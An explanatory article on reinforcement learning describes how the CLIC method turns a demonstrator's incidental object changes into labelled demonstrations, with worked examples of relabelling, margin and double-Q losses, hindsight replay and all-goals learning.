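# Learning goals from a demonstrator's incidental actions

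## Background: policies that can pursue many goals, and learning from demonstrations

An artificial agent can learn more from watching another agent than that agent meant to show. Every change the watched agent makes to the world is an example of how to make that change, even if the agent made it only in passing. For example, an adult tidying a room picks up bricks, opens the toy box and drops the bricks in. A child who is watching can learn how to lift a brick and how to open the box, although the adult was only trying to clear the floor.

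*CLIC* (Fournier, Colas and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns this way, and gives tidying as its example. The program, also named CLIC, shares a small simulated world of objects with a second agent, Bob. It can observe Bob's actions but not his goals, and it receives no reward from the world. Below, the learner is the agent that watches and trains, and the demonstrator is the agent it watches, whether or not that agent means to teach. CLIC draws on two older lines of research, reinforcement learning with many goals and learning from demonstrations.

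### States, actions and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world, $s$ (for example, its own position and whether the box is open), and takes an action, $a$. The world then moves to a new state, $s'$, and the agent receives a reward, $r$. A transition is one such step, made up of $s$, $a$ and $s'$. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions from the start of an episode to its end. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

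A policy maps states to actions. The agent looks for a policy that earns the largest total discounted reward, where a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. A short route to a reward is therefore worth more than a long one.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values needs no further plan, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After every transition the agent adjusts one estimate:

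$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The new evidence, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards this sum.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor. Going through the door at the end gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let all estimates start at 0. The first time the agent goes through the door, its estimate for that last step rises to 0.5, and no other estimate changes. On the second walk, the estimate for the second-to-last step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, and each later walk spreads value back one more step from the door.

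The formula doesn't depend on who took action $a$ or why. It also uses the best next action, even if a different action came next. Researchers call such a method off-policy because it can improve one policy with data that another policy produced. An off-policy learner can keep old transitions in a replay buffer and train on them again later, and it can also train on Bob's transitions. However, Watkins's proof that the estimates converge to the true values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state over and over, and a demonstrator who knows the way covers only a narrow range of states and actions.

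### One policy for many goals

An ordinary Q-function is specific to a single task, but a delivery robot has a new destination with every parcel. For such cases, Kaelbling (1993) proposed DG-learning in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. The algorithm estimates $DG(s,a,g)$, the expected number of steps from state $s$ to a goal state $g$ when the agent begins with action $a$. A policy that takes both the current state and the goal as inputs, as this one does, is called a goal-conditioned policy.

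After each move, Kaelbling's agent could update its estimates for every goal, whichever one it had been heading for, because the update only looks one step ahead from the state where the agent landed. *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* describes the goal as "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". The agent learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. However, its table needed an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A world with five actions and 1,000 states, each a possible goal, requires five million entries.

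A neural network can replace the table. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained one network to estimate values for any pair of state and goal. They reasoned that goals have as much structure as states do, so the network can estimate values for goals it wasn't trained on. For example, a good route to the chair is nearly a good route to the table beside it. In one test, they trained the network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and its value estimates then led an agent to goals in the fourth room. The test took place under favorable conditions, since the experimenters supplied correct values for the training goals and the network had already encountered the fourth room's squares as states, though not as goals.

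*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal as a yes-or-no test of a state, such as "the object is within a small distance of this point". Requiring one exact state is the strictest kind of test. Fournier and colleagues prefer looser tests for a practical reason. If a goal must specify the whole state, a learner trying to open the box also has to put every other object in a particular position, and if one of those objects is beyond its control, no sequence of actions will reach the goal. Each of CLIC's goals therefore concerns only one object.

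*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of a goal as a pair: a compact description that the policy takes as input, and a goal-achievement function that measures how well a state satisfies the goal. Q-learning can be used with such goals if each Q-value takes the goal as an extra input and the achievement function supplies the reward. This function is useful to a learner that watches others because it applies to any state, including states that somebody else brought about.

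### Why goal rewards are hard to learn from

The simplest reward for a goal is a fixed amount when the agent reaches it and zero before then. Researchers call such rewards sparse. In the corridor, updates leave every estimate at 0 until the agent first happens to go through the door. *A tale of two goals* (2025) points out that an untrained agent may rarely or never reach the goal, which can stop learning altogether.

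Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem that isolates the difficulty. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A standard deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) could solve the task with up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows, but failed beyond that. With 40 bits there are more than a trillion rows, so even an agent that explores a lot will almost never hit the target. With hindsight experience replay, which also trains the agent on goals that its failed attempts happened to reach, the same network solved the task with up to 50 bits.

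Agents can fail in much smaller worlds too. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained goal-conditioned agents on an open 8-by-8 grid with 16 moves per episode. No two squares are more than 14 moves apart, so a perfect policy would never fail. Across 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the agents reached the goal from 44% of starting points on average, with success rates ranging from 26% to 67%.

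A reward can be sparse in space, because few actions earn it, or in time, because it comes late. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Their agent commits to a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. When the target was small, learning time grew exponentially with the squared distance between the agent's initial aim and the target, and with the number of spatial dimensions, but hardly depended on the number of time steps. Large variation in the starting conditions cut the slowdown from exponential to polynomial. Because most of the reward came at the end, the agent learned to hit the target first and straightened its path afterwards. The model is linear and its agent cannot react on the way, so these results may not hold for a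 robot in a kitchen. Still, if learning is slow mainly because the agent seldom hits the target, trajectories from someone who does hit it should help a lot.

Some ways around sparse rewards need no demonstrator. An engineer can write a denser reward, such as one that grows as the object nears its target, but this takes skill and knowledge of the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a brick-stacking robot whose reward had five fairly complicated terms, each of which needed careful weighting. Training can also start with easy versions of the task. Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, grow a set of practice starts outward from the goal and a set of practice goals outward from the start, until the two meet. Their method reached 95% success at climbing a 0.4-metre box in roughly 65% fewer training iterations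 than the best rival method.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which trains a network on the expert's recorded states and actions to predict the action from the state, much as one trains an image classifier to predict a label from a picture. The method needs no reward and no trial and error. Imitation from expert demonstrations has become a dominant technique in self-driving vehicles and robotics, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

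The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors compound. One wrong action can take the learner to a state that the expert's demonstrations don't cover, where its next prediction is worse. Even without compounding, a learner that errs on 1% of steps completes a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. When the actions are discrete, the damage from compounding grows at most with the square of the task's length. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in the worst case for robotic control, the damage can double with every step. A low prediction error on the demonstrations therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will complete the task, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other embodied systems, recommends that developers also test a cloned policy on complete tasks.

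Fournier and colleagues address a different weakness of learning from demonstrations, which usually assumes that the expert acts in order to guide the learner and shows only one task, which the learner does not have to identify. Neither assumption holds for the adult in the playroom or for Bob. Suppose Bob starts in the middle of a room. On some days he goes left to work on a jigsaw puzzle, and on others he goes right to open a lock. A policy cloned from Bob's behavior learns to go left about as often as he did, but it has no input for telling it to open the lock. A goal-conditioned policy has such an input, but training one on Bob's trajectories requires a goal label for each trajectory, and Bob does not supply any.

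CLIC keeps two other common assumptions: that Bob is good at what he does, apart from random slips the experimenters build in, and that the learner can see his actions as well as their effects.

### Three things called a goal

So which goal should the learner write down? The word covers three different things here.

One is the intended goal, which is what the demonstrator was trying to bring about. Colas and colleagues base their account of it on the work of the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who define a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that an organism commits itself to approach or avoid. The adult's intended goal was a clear floor. That goal guided every movement, but a record of the movements doesn't include it.

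The trajectory also achieved certain outcomes: the box is open, the bricks are inside it, and the floor is clear. A learner can find these outcomes by running its goal-achievement functions over the recorded states. There are usually many, and the intended goal may not be among them. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Any achieved outcome other than the intended goal is an incidental outcome, including the steps on the way to that goal.

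The word "goal" also refers to what the learner later pursues, whether someone gives its policy that goal as input or it picks the goal itself. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call this the commanded goal. In their example, an agent walks past the dentist on its way to the supermarket, and that walk becomes useful when someone later sends it to the dentist. The learner can pursue only goals its designers allowed for. If they defined goals only for single objects, nobody can ask it to clear the floor, even if it has often watched an adult do so.

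Research on agents that learn from their own attempts makes similar distinctions. *MapGo* (2021) separates the goal that the environment sets from the goal the agent aims at while it gathers experience. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) distinguishes the original goal, the outcome achieved and the goal that the agent attaches to the attempt afterwards, and uses any mismatch between the original goal and the outcome as negative feedback. This requires a record of the original goal, which a learner watching Bob lacks. The learner therefore cannot compute the mismatch, and a failed attempt at one thing may look exactly like a success at another. It does have a list of outcomes that occurred while Bob was acting, and the question is how much it can learn from that list without knowing which of them, if any, he was trying to achieve.

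## Turning one watched trajectory into demonstrations of everything it changed

CLIC uses the whole list. Each time Bob changes an object, the learner stores everything he did up to that moment as a demonstration of how to make that change. It never tries to work out which changes he wanted. How well this works depends a good deal on what counts as an object and a change, and on how the learner trains on actions Bob took for a different reason.

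### The grid and its objects

Fournier and colleagues built a grid world of 11 by 11 cells. An agent in it can move up, down, left or right, or touch the cell where it stands. Each attempt starts in the centre of the grid and ends when the agent reaches its goal or after 200 steps. The main version contains six objects, including a box, a lock and a jigsaw puzzle.

The objects have no shape or weight. Each one is an ordered list of cells, and an agent operates the object by visiting those cells in order and touching each of them. The list stands in for the several steps that handling a real object usually takes, so an object with a longer list is harder to operate. The learner doesn't know the lists. It observes one number per object, which records how far somebody has got with it. The full state is the agent's position plus these six numbers:

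$$s = (x, y, o_1, o_2, o_3, o_4, o_5, o_6)$$

When the learner watches Bob, it records the same eight numbers with Bob's position in place of its own. Bob's transitions therefore have the same format as the learner's, so the learner can train one network on both.

In the main version, no two objects share a cell on their lists, so an agent can operate each one without touching the others. Fournier and colleagues also built a nested version, in which the list for each object begins with everything needed for the object before it. They illustrate this with a jigsaw piece, which an agent has to place before it can finish the puzzle. Similarly, an agent has to turn a door's handle before it can open the door. With six objects nested like this, an agent has to operate objects 1 to 5 before it can operate object 6.

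At every step there is also a 25% chance that the agent repeats its previous action instead of taking the one it has just chosen. If Bob walks right to a cell he needs to touch, one time in four he will take another step right instead and have to come back. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced these "sticky actions" for Atari games, to stop programs from scoring well by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In the game Asterix, a memorising program called the Brute scored 6,909 points on average without sticky actions and 308 with them, while a deep Q-network dropped only from 3,501 to 3,123. In CLIC's world, too, a learner that replayed Bob's moves in order would soon be in the wrong place, so it needs a policy that chooses each move based on the current state.

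### A reward for one object at a time

The world gives no reward, so the learner has to calculate its own. The calculation takes two vectors. The goal vector $g$ holds a desired value for every entry in the state, and the weight vector $w$ sets how much each entry counts. When the agent arrives in a new state $s'$, its reward is

$$R_{g,w}(s') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sum_i w_i\,(s'_i - g_i) = 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

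CLIC uses one-hot weights, with a weight of 1 for one object and 0 for every other entry, so the other entries add nothing to the sum. The reward is therefore 0 exactly when the chosen object has its desired value in $g$, regardless of where the agent is or what state the other five objects are in.

The formula would work badly with several weights above zero, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a learner should bring both a lamp and a door to the value 1, and gives each a weight of 1. If the lamp is at 0 and the door is at 2, the errors of −1 and +1 add up to 0, so the learner counts this as success although neither object is right. Adding up the absolute errors would avoid this. The problem doesn't arise in CLIC, because it controls only one object at a time.

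The corridor agent earned 1 for getting through the door and 0 for every other step. CLIC's learner loses 1 for every step on which the object is not yet in the desired state, so its Q-values are zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a shorter route. With a discount of 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of −1 − 0.9, or −1.9. A goal six steps away has a value of about −4.1, and an unreachable goal has a value of −10.

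### From six transitions to twelve

Fournier and colleagues' relabelling rule is that if Bob at some point set object $i$ to the value $g$, his actions up to that point are a demonstration of setting object $i$ to $g$. They say this is in the spirit of hindsight experience replay, which relabels an agent's own failed attempts in the same way.

The rule can be followed by hand in a smaller world, a single row of cells numbered from 0. An agent can go left, go right or touch the cell it is in (ACT). The world has three objects: a handle, a door and a lamp. The handle needs a touch in cell 2. The door needs a touch in cell 2 and then another in cell 4, and its value goes up by 1 with each. The lamp is somewhere Bob doesn't go. Bob starts in cell 0, and his actions are right, right, ACT, right, right, ACT. Each state in the table lists his position, the handle, the door and the lamp, in that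 order. The last three columns give the reward the learner calculates for each copy it stores.

| Step | State before | Action | State after | Copy for handle = 1 | Copy for door = 1 | Copy for door = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | right | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | right | (2, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | ACT | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
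| 4 | (2, 1, 1, 0) | right | (3, 1, 1, 0) | none | none | −1 |
| 5 | (3, 1, 1, 0) | right | (4, 1, 1, 0) | none | none | −1 |
| 6 | (4, 1, 1, 0) | ACT | (4, 1, 2, 0) | none | none | 0 |
| Copies | | | | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The six transitions have become twelve labelled copies. The third transition has a reward of 0 in two columns and −1 in another, because the same touch completes the change to the handle but leaves the door half done. The columns for handle = 1 and door = 1 stop after step 3 because none of Bob's later actions contributed to those changes.

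If Bob had announced that he wanted the door open, and the learner had used only that goal, it would have had just the six copies in the last column. The other six come from changes he made on the way, but half of them are redundant because the handle = 1 and door = 1 columns are identical. In this world, turning the handle always brings the door to 1, so the learner has stored the same lesson under two goals. Fournier and colleagues simplified their experiments by asking only for each object's final value, which they scale to 1. In our example door = 1 is an intermediate value, so that restriction would remove its column and leave nine copies.

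CLIC makes copies only for changes that happened, so it makes none for the lamp. The learner could have stored Bob's six steps as an example of how not to switch on the lamp, with a reward of −1 throughout, and some other methods do use trajectories this way. In the supermarket example, Matthews and colleagues count the same walk as a success for reaching the dentist and as a negative example for reaching the office.

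It also relabels only what Bob does. In Fournier and colleagues' pseudo-code, the learner stores its own transitions only under the object it was trying to control. If it accidentally turns the handle while practising on the lamp, it stores those steps under the lamp.

### Why Q-learning on the copies is not enough

The copies are ordinary transitions with rewards, so the learner could add them to its replay buffer and run Q-learning on them. The difficulty is that they contain no examples of the actions Bob did not take.

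A learner trains on the copies for door = 2, starting with every Q-value at 0. Bob's first step to the right earned −1. After many updates on the same data, the estimates for that step and his next four actions settle at −1. The learner has no data on going left or touching the floor in any of those cells, so its estimates for those actions stay at 0. If it picks the action with the highest value, it will avoid what Bob did in each cell. It could find out by trial and error that the alternatives are worse, but then the demonstration would have saved it little work.

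*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik et al., 2017) describes the general form of this problem. A network's estimates for actions that nobody took are not grounded in data. Each Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state, so the network learns from the largest of these ungrounded estimates and passes the error back to earlier states.

Their remedy is a second loss. (A loss is a measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the network.) CLIC uses it with an object and a desired value added to each Q-value, which the formula below leaves out to save space. If Bob took action $a_B$ in state $s_B$, the large-margin loss is

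$$J_I = \max_a \bigl[\,Q(s_B,a) + l(a_B,a)\,\bigr] - Q(s_B,a_B)$$

The margin $l(a_B,a)$ is 0 for Bob's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the network values Bob's action at −2.0 and the best alternative at −1.5. Adding the margin raises the alternative to −0.5 and leaves Bob's action at −2.0. The loss is the larger of these two numbers minus the value of Bob's action, or −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. Training raises the value of Bob's action and lowers that of the alternative. The loss reaches zero once Bob's action is valued at least 1 higher than every other action, for example at −1.2 against −2.2.

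This calculation uses only the strongest rival. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that averages over every rival within the margin. If the other three actions in the example had values of −1.8, −2.3 and −3.5, the strict loss would average 1.5, 1.2 and 0.7 and leave out the last action, which is already outside the margin. The stricter loss did considerably better in block-building tasks with many possible actions. It would probably help CLIC less, because CLIC has only four rivals whose values it needs to lower.

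### Why the margin loss needs Q-learning beside it

The margin loss compares actions within a single state and doesn't tie the values in one state to those in the next. A network trained on it alone could rank Bob's actions first everywhere without its values reflecting how far away the goal is. Hester and colleagues kept the Q-learning loss so that the learner would have sound estimates to improve once it began to practise by itself.

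CLIC takes its version of the Q-learning loss from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is likely to be too high if the estimates contain errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that when $m$ actions in a state are equally good and their estimates are off by random amounts between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. With CLIC's five actions, that is 0.67, or two-thirds of the penalty for a step.

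Double DQN reduces this bias by using two networks. One is the network in training, $Q$. The other, $\tilde{Q}$, is an older copy of it that the program refreshes from time to time. The current network picks the next action and the older copy supplies its value:

$$J_{DQ} = \Bigl[\,r + \gamma\,\tilde{Q}\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr) - Q(s,a)\Bigr]^2$$

If the current network overestimates an action's value by chance, the copy is less likely to overestimate it too. Van Hasselt and colleagues looked at two Atari games where an ordinary deep Q-network's overestimates were extreme. They found that its scores fell when the overestimates began, and that learning with Double DQN was much more stable.

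When CLIC imitates Bob, it minimises the sum of the two losses. Hester and colleagues had already tested this combination on 42 Atari games, with demonstrations from a human player. Over the first million steps, their program outscored a strong deep Q-network trained without demonstrations on 41 of the games, and it learned to outplay the best demonstration on 14. A network that only imitated the human scored below the human on every game. They tried removing the margin loss on two games, and the program started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Filling the replay buffer with demonstrations without adding a supervised loss also did worse on both games. This is good evidence that a learner needs something like the margin loss to benefit from demonstrations.

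But it doesn't settle the question for CLIC, because the human demonstrator in Hester and colleagues' work was playing for the same score that the program was learning to earn. CLIC applies the margin loss to every object that changed. When it trains on the handle copies, it treats Bob's actions as the best way to turn the handle, even if he was thinking only of the door. This does no harm in the row of cells, because he took the shortest route to the handle, but incidental demonstrations are not always that direct.

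The two losses can also conflict when Bob's aim is clear. Suppose he needs to reach a cell one row up and one column to the right. Going up first and going right first are equally good, so their true Q-values are equal, or nearly equal with sticky actions. If Bob goes up, the margin loss stays above zero until the Q-value of "up" is at least 1 higher than that of "right", while the Q-learning loss pulls the two values back together. Such ties are common in an open grid. The learner may pick up Bob's arbitrary habits for a while, and it relies on its own practice to correct the values.

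### The loop

In outline, CLIC's program runs as follows.

1. The learner picks an object to practise on. It favours objects on which its success rate has recently changed.
2. It acts until the object has the desired value or 200 steps have passed, and stores each transition in a replay buffer with room for 100,000.
3. After every step, it draws 64 transitions from the buffer and reduces the double DQN loss on them.
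4. Every 5,000 steps, Bob performs 25 trajectories. The learner labels them by the relabelling rule, then puts the copies both in the replay buffer and in a separate set.
5. The learner takes 100 imitation steps. In each one it picks an object, draws 64 copies from the separate set and reduces the sum of the double DQN and margin losses.
6. It empties the separate set and goes back to practising.

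The learner therefore makes 5,000 ordinary updates for every 100 that include the margin loss. Bob's transitions still influence the learner after those 100 updates, because copies stay in the replay buffer until newer data replace them, but the learner then trains on them with only the double DQN loss. Hester and colleagues' program, by contrast, trained on the demonstrations for 750,000 updates before it made its first move, never deleted them, and kept applying the margin loss to them throughout.

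While practising, the learner chooses actions at random using a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so actions with higher Q-values are more likely. If the Q-value of Bob's action is ahead of the other four by exactly the margin of 1, the learner takes that action about 40% of the time and each of the others about 15% of the time. A learner fresh from imitation therefore favours Bob's choices but still often tries others. Many Q-learning programs instead take a fully random action with a probability that falls during training. Fournier and colleagues rejected this because a single timetable doesn't suit objects that need different amounts of exploration. Under softmax, the learner keeps exploring an object as long as its Q-values for that object are close together.

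The network takes the state and the desired value as input and outputs a Q-value for every combination of object and action. Two closely related programs also feed the choice of object into the network. When Fournier and colleagues tried this, the network generalized too much from one object to another and gave high Q-values to objects it had not learned to control.

### What the learner picked up from Bob

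Fournier and colleagues measured competence on each object as the success rate over the last 100 attempts, then averaged it across objects. They ran each experiment ten times and plotted the median.

In the world with six separate objects, they compared a Bob who did nothing, one who acted on objects 1, 2 and 3, and one who acted on all six. The more objects Bob acted on, the faster the learner gained control of the world. When Bob acted on three, the learner first imitated him until its average competence reached about 0.5, the score for mastering only those three objects. It then explored the other three by itself.

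This experiment shows that the learner can sort unlabelled demonstrations by object. It provides little evidence about incidental outcomes, because there were hardly any. The objects share no cells and Bob acts efficiently, so a typical trajectory changes only the object he meant to change. The learner can then identify his intended goal from the list of what changed.

The nested world is a better test, but it is much harder for an agent to learn alone, because acting at random seldom gets it to the later objects. In the row of cells, for example, an agent choosing at random among three actions has a 1 in 27 chance of turning the handle in its first three steps and a 1 in 729 chance of opening the door in its first six. CLIC's learner has 200 steps per attempt, but each further object still makes success by luck much rarer.

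Here one Bob did nothing, one aimed only at object 4, and one aimed only at objects 5 and 6. With the Bob who aimed at 5 and 6, the learner gained control of those two objects and also of the earlier ones he had to operate on the way, though none of these had been his goal. With the Bob who aimed at object 4, the learner gained control of objects 1 to 4, but objects 5 and 6, which this Bob never demonstrated, were too hard for it to discover by itself.

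The incidental demonstrations in this world are about as good as such demonstrations can be. To reach object 6, Bob must pass through all the others in order, so each of his trajectories begins with an efficient demonstration of object 1, which extends into one of object 2, and so on. There are also many of them. If every object took the same number of extra steps, a trajectory ending at object 6 would yield an average of 3.5 labelled copies of each transition, counting only final values.

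It is harder to tell how much the extra labels contributed, because the experiment varies what Bob does but keeps the labelling rule the same. A learner that labelled each trajectory only with the last object Bob changed would have been a useful comparison. It might still have learned something about the earlier objects through practice, since a policy for reaching object 5 operates objects 1 to 4 along the way.

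Bob also performed many trajectories, about 2,000 by step 400,000, which the nested experiments reach. Hester and colleagues' human demonstrator played each Atari game between three and twelve times. Fournier and colleagues note that researchers usually limit the number of demonstrations when the demonstrator is a person, but that they did not try to because Bob is a program. Their results therefore don't show how much a learner could gain from a handful of chance observations.

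More recent evidence that unplanned outcomes are worth learning from comes from agents that learn only from their own experience. Matthews and colleagues trained agents in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, with 512 goals such as holding five pieces of wood or standing beside a furnace. Like CLIC's network, theirs outputs values for all goals together. Their method updates all 512 goals from every transition, whereas CLIC picks one object for each imitation step. Updating every goal made training only 34% slower than updating a single goal, while relabelling the data separately for each goal was 264 times slower than their method.

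An ordinary goal-conditioned network never learned one of the goals, picking up a piece of coal, on its own. The all-goals network could learn from times when the agent came across coal while pursuing something else, and it soon managed the task clumsily. When Matthews and colleagues let it guide an ordinary network, the agent succeeded often enough for the ordinary network to learn the task well. The all-goals network did worse than ordinary ones on many easy goals, probably because it has to divide its capacity among all 512, so the two networks worked better together than either did alone. These agents had no Bob, but the coal result is a direct example of an agent learning a goal from times when nobody was pursuing it.

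### What CLIC takes for granted

CLIC starts with a world already divided into objects, each described by a number that the learner can read without error. Most of the relabelling rule's simplicity comes from this, since the learner can find out what Bob changed by comparing two short lists of numbers. Fournier and colleagues deliberately set aside the problem of discovering the objects, but a robot with a camera would have to solve it. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with part of this problem by marking the target object's pixels in each camera image. The marks can come from an object detector, a colour filter or, in simulation, the object's true position. A robot can use them to locate a door, but would need something more to determine whether the door is half open.

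The learner also sees which action Bob takes at every step. Without the actions, it could still list what he changed, but it couldn't compute either loss, because both formulas use the action. Bob has the same five actions as the learner, so "right" means the same thing for both. A robot watching a person, by contrast, would have to translate hand movements into commands for its own motors.

The world is also small and discrete. If each object had only two states, done and not done, the 11 by 11 grid with six objects would have 7,744 states. The network is correspondingly small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Fournier and colleagues expect the main ideas to carry over to continuous movement with a different learning algorithm, and to objects the learner discovers for itself, but they did not test this.

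Bob also acts alone while he performs a trajectory, and no object changes unless he touches it. The relabelling rule attributes every change during the trajectory to him, which is always correct in this setting. It would sometimes be wrong in a playroom with a second child or an open window.

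## Which outcomes to attach to a trajectory as goals

In CLIC, a goal is one object at one value, so each of Bob's trajectories offers the learner only a handful of goals. Most agents have far more to choose from. If any state can serve as a goal, an agent can label each transition with any state that came later in the same attempt. An attempt of 50 steps then yields 1,275 possible relabelled transitions, many of which would teach the agent nothing. A relabelling method therefore needs a rule for picking goals, or a way to use all of them with little computation.

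### A later state from the same attempt

With hindsight experience replay, an agent stores each transition with the goal it was pursuing, then stores copies with goals taken from states it reached. This requires a function that turns any state into a goal that the state satisfies. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, the function returns the position of the object on the table but not the position of the arm.

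They compared four rules for picking the extra goals. Suppose an arm should slide a puck to position 10, and the puck's successive positions are 0, 0, 3, 6 and 7. The rules treat the transition from 3 to 6 differently:

- "Final" always uses the last position, 7.
- "Future" draws at random from the positions that came after the transition began, here 6 and 7.
- "Episode" draws from the whole attempt, so it may pick 0 or 3, which the puck has already left.
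- "Random" draws from everything the agent has encountered in training, so it may pick a position that this attempt never came near.

The test tasks were pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air, all in simulation and with only a yes-or-no reward. Without relabelling, the agent solved none of them. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress on sliding and none on the other two. With relabelling, the agent solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly under every rule except "random", but it solved sliding that well only under "future". Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to reach. Lifting was made easier by starting half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper, though the team later found that the agent could learn without this if some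 of the targets were on the table.

"Future" worked best with four or eight relabelled copies for each original, so 80% or 89% of the training data had goals the agent had not been pursuing. Beyond eight, results got worse because too little of the data still had its original goal. Relabelling also helped when every attempt had the same target, so practice on other goals evidently carries over to the wanted one. The agent learned faster still when the targets varied. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

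CLIC uses the same trick on somebody else's trajectory. Bob's goal is hidden, so the learner can't mix in copies of his transitions with their original goal, and it relies on its own practice for transitions of that kind. CLIC is also stricter about which goals it attaches, because it uses only changes as goals. If the arm misses the puck altogether, "final" and "future" both attach the goal "puck at 0", which the puck satisfied from the start, so the learner can learn from the copies only that a puck stays put when nobody touches it. CLIC would make no copies of such an attempt.

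### Every goal at once

Kaelbling's agent didn't need to choose which outcomes to use as goals, because it updated its estimates for every goal after each move. This took little computation because the estimates were stored in a table. A network that takes the goal as an input has to process each transition once for each goal, which means 512 times in the survival game Craftax.

The all-goals network that Matthews and colleagues trained in Craftax avoids this by leaving the goal out of the input. Their method, Learning Everything all at Once (LEO), gives the network only the state. The network then outputs a whole table of Q-values, with a row for each goal and a column for each action. An earlier program, Q-Map, had done this for positions on a screen, and LEO extends it to any finite list of goals. After a transition, the program checks which goals the new state satisfies and reduces the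 loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl(\mathbf{R}(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbf{Q}(s',a') - \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

The symbols in bold are lists with one entry per goal, so a single pass updates all 512 estimates for the action taken, and updating every goal takes little extra time. The formula does not include the goal that the agent was pursuing. To act, the agent reads the row for the goal it has been given and takes the action with the highest value.

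However, the all-goals network is weak on easy goals. A network that receives the goal "collect wood" as an input can use all its layers for that goal, while LEO's has to form one description of the state that works for every goal. Matthews and colleagues call this late fusion, because state and goal are combined only at the last layer. LEO did worse overall than the same learning algorithm with hindsight relabelling in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, but much better in the full game. They also varied the number of goals. As they added more, the success rate of an agent that learned only from its commanded goals fell steadily, while LEO's levelled off beyond about 150 goals.

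Their remedy, Dual LEO, trains an all-goals network and an ordinary goal-conditioned network on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of their Q-values:

$$Q = 0.3\,Q_{\text{LEO}} + 0.7\,Q_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The coal example shows why the average works. Suppose a few accidental finds have led the all-goals network to assign a value of 0.2 to digging and 0.1 to walking on. The ordinary network has had no commanded successes to learn from, so it assigns about 0 to both. The weighted average is then 0.06 for digging and 0.03 for walking, so the agent digs. It now sometimes finds coal on command, where before it found coal only by accident, and the ordinary network can learn from those successes. Later, in some other state, the ordinary network might assign 0.8 to digging and 0.5 to walking, while the cruder all-goals network wrongly ranks walking higher,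 at 0.3 against 0.2. The weighted average is 0.62 for digging and 0.44 for walking, so the agent follows the ordinary network's ranking and digs. These values are invented, but Matthews and colleagues observed this sequence in training.

They found the same pattern in the simpler game. Partway through training, only the all-goals network could achieve the nine goals with the lowest nonzero success rates, while the ordinary network was better at most of the goals the agent had largely learned.

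However, updating every goal doesn't help with an outcome that never occurs in the data. After a billion steps in the full game, this version of Dual LEO collected one piece of coal in 57% of attempts, two in 23%, three in 7% and four in 1%, but its success rate for making an iron pickaxe was still 0%. A demonstrator who can make a pickaxe would be useful for learning that goal.

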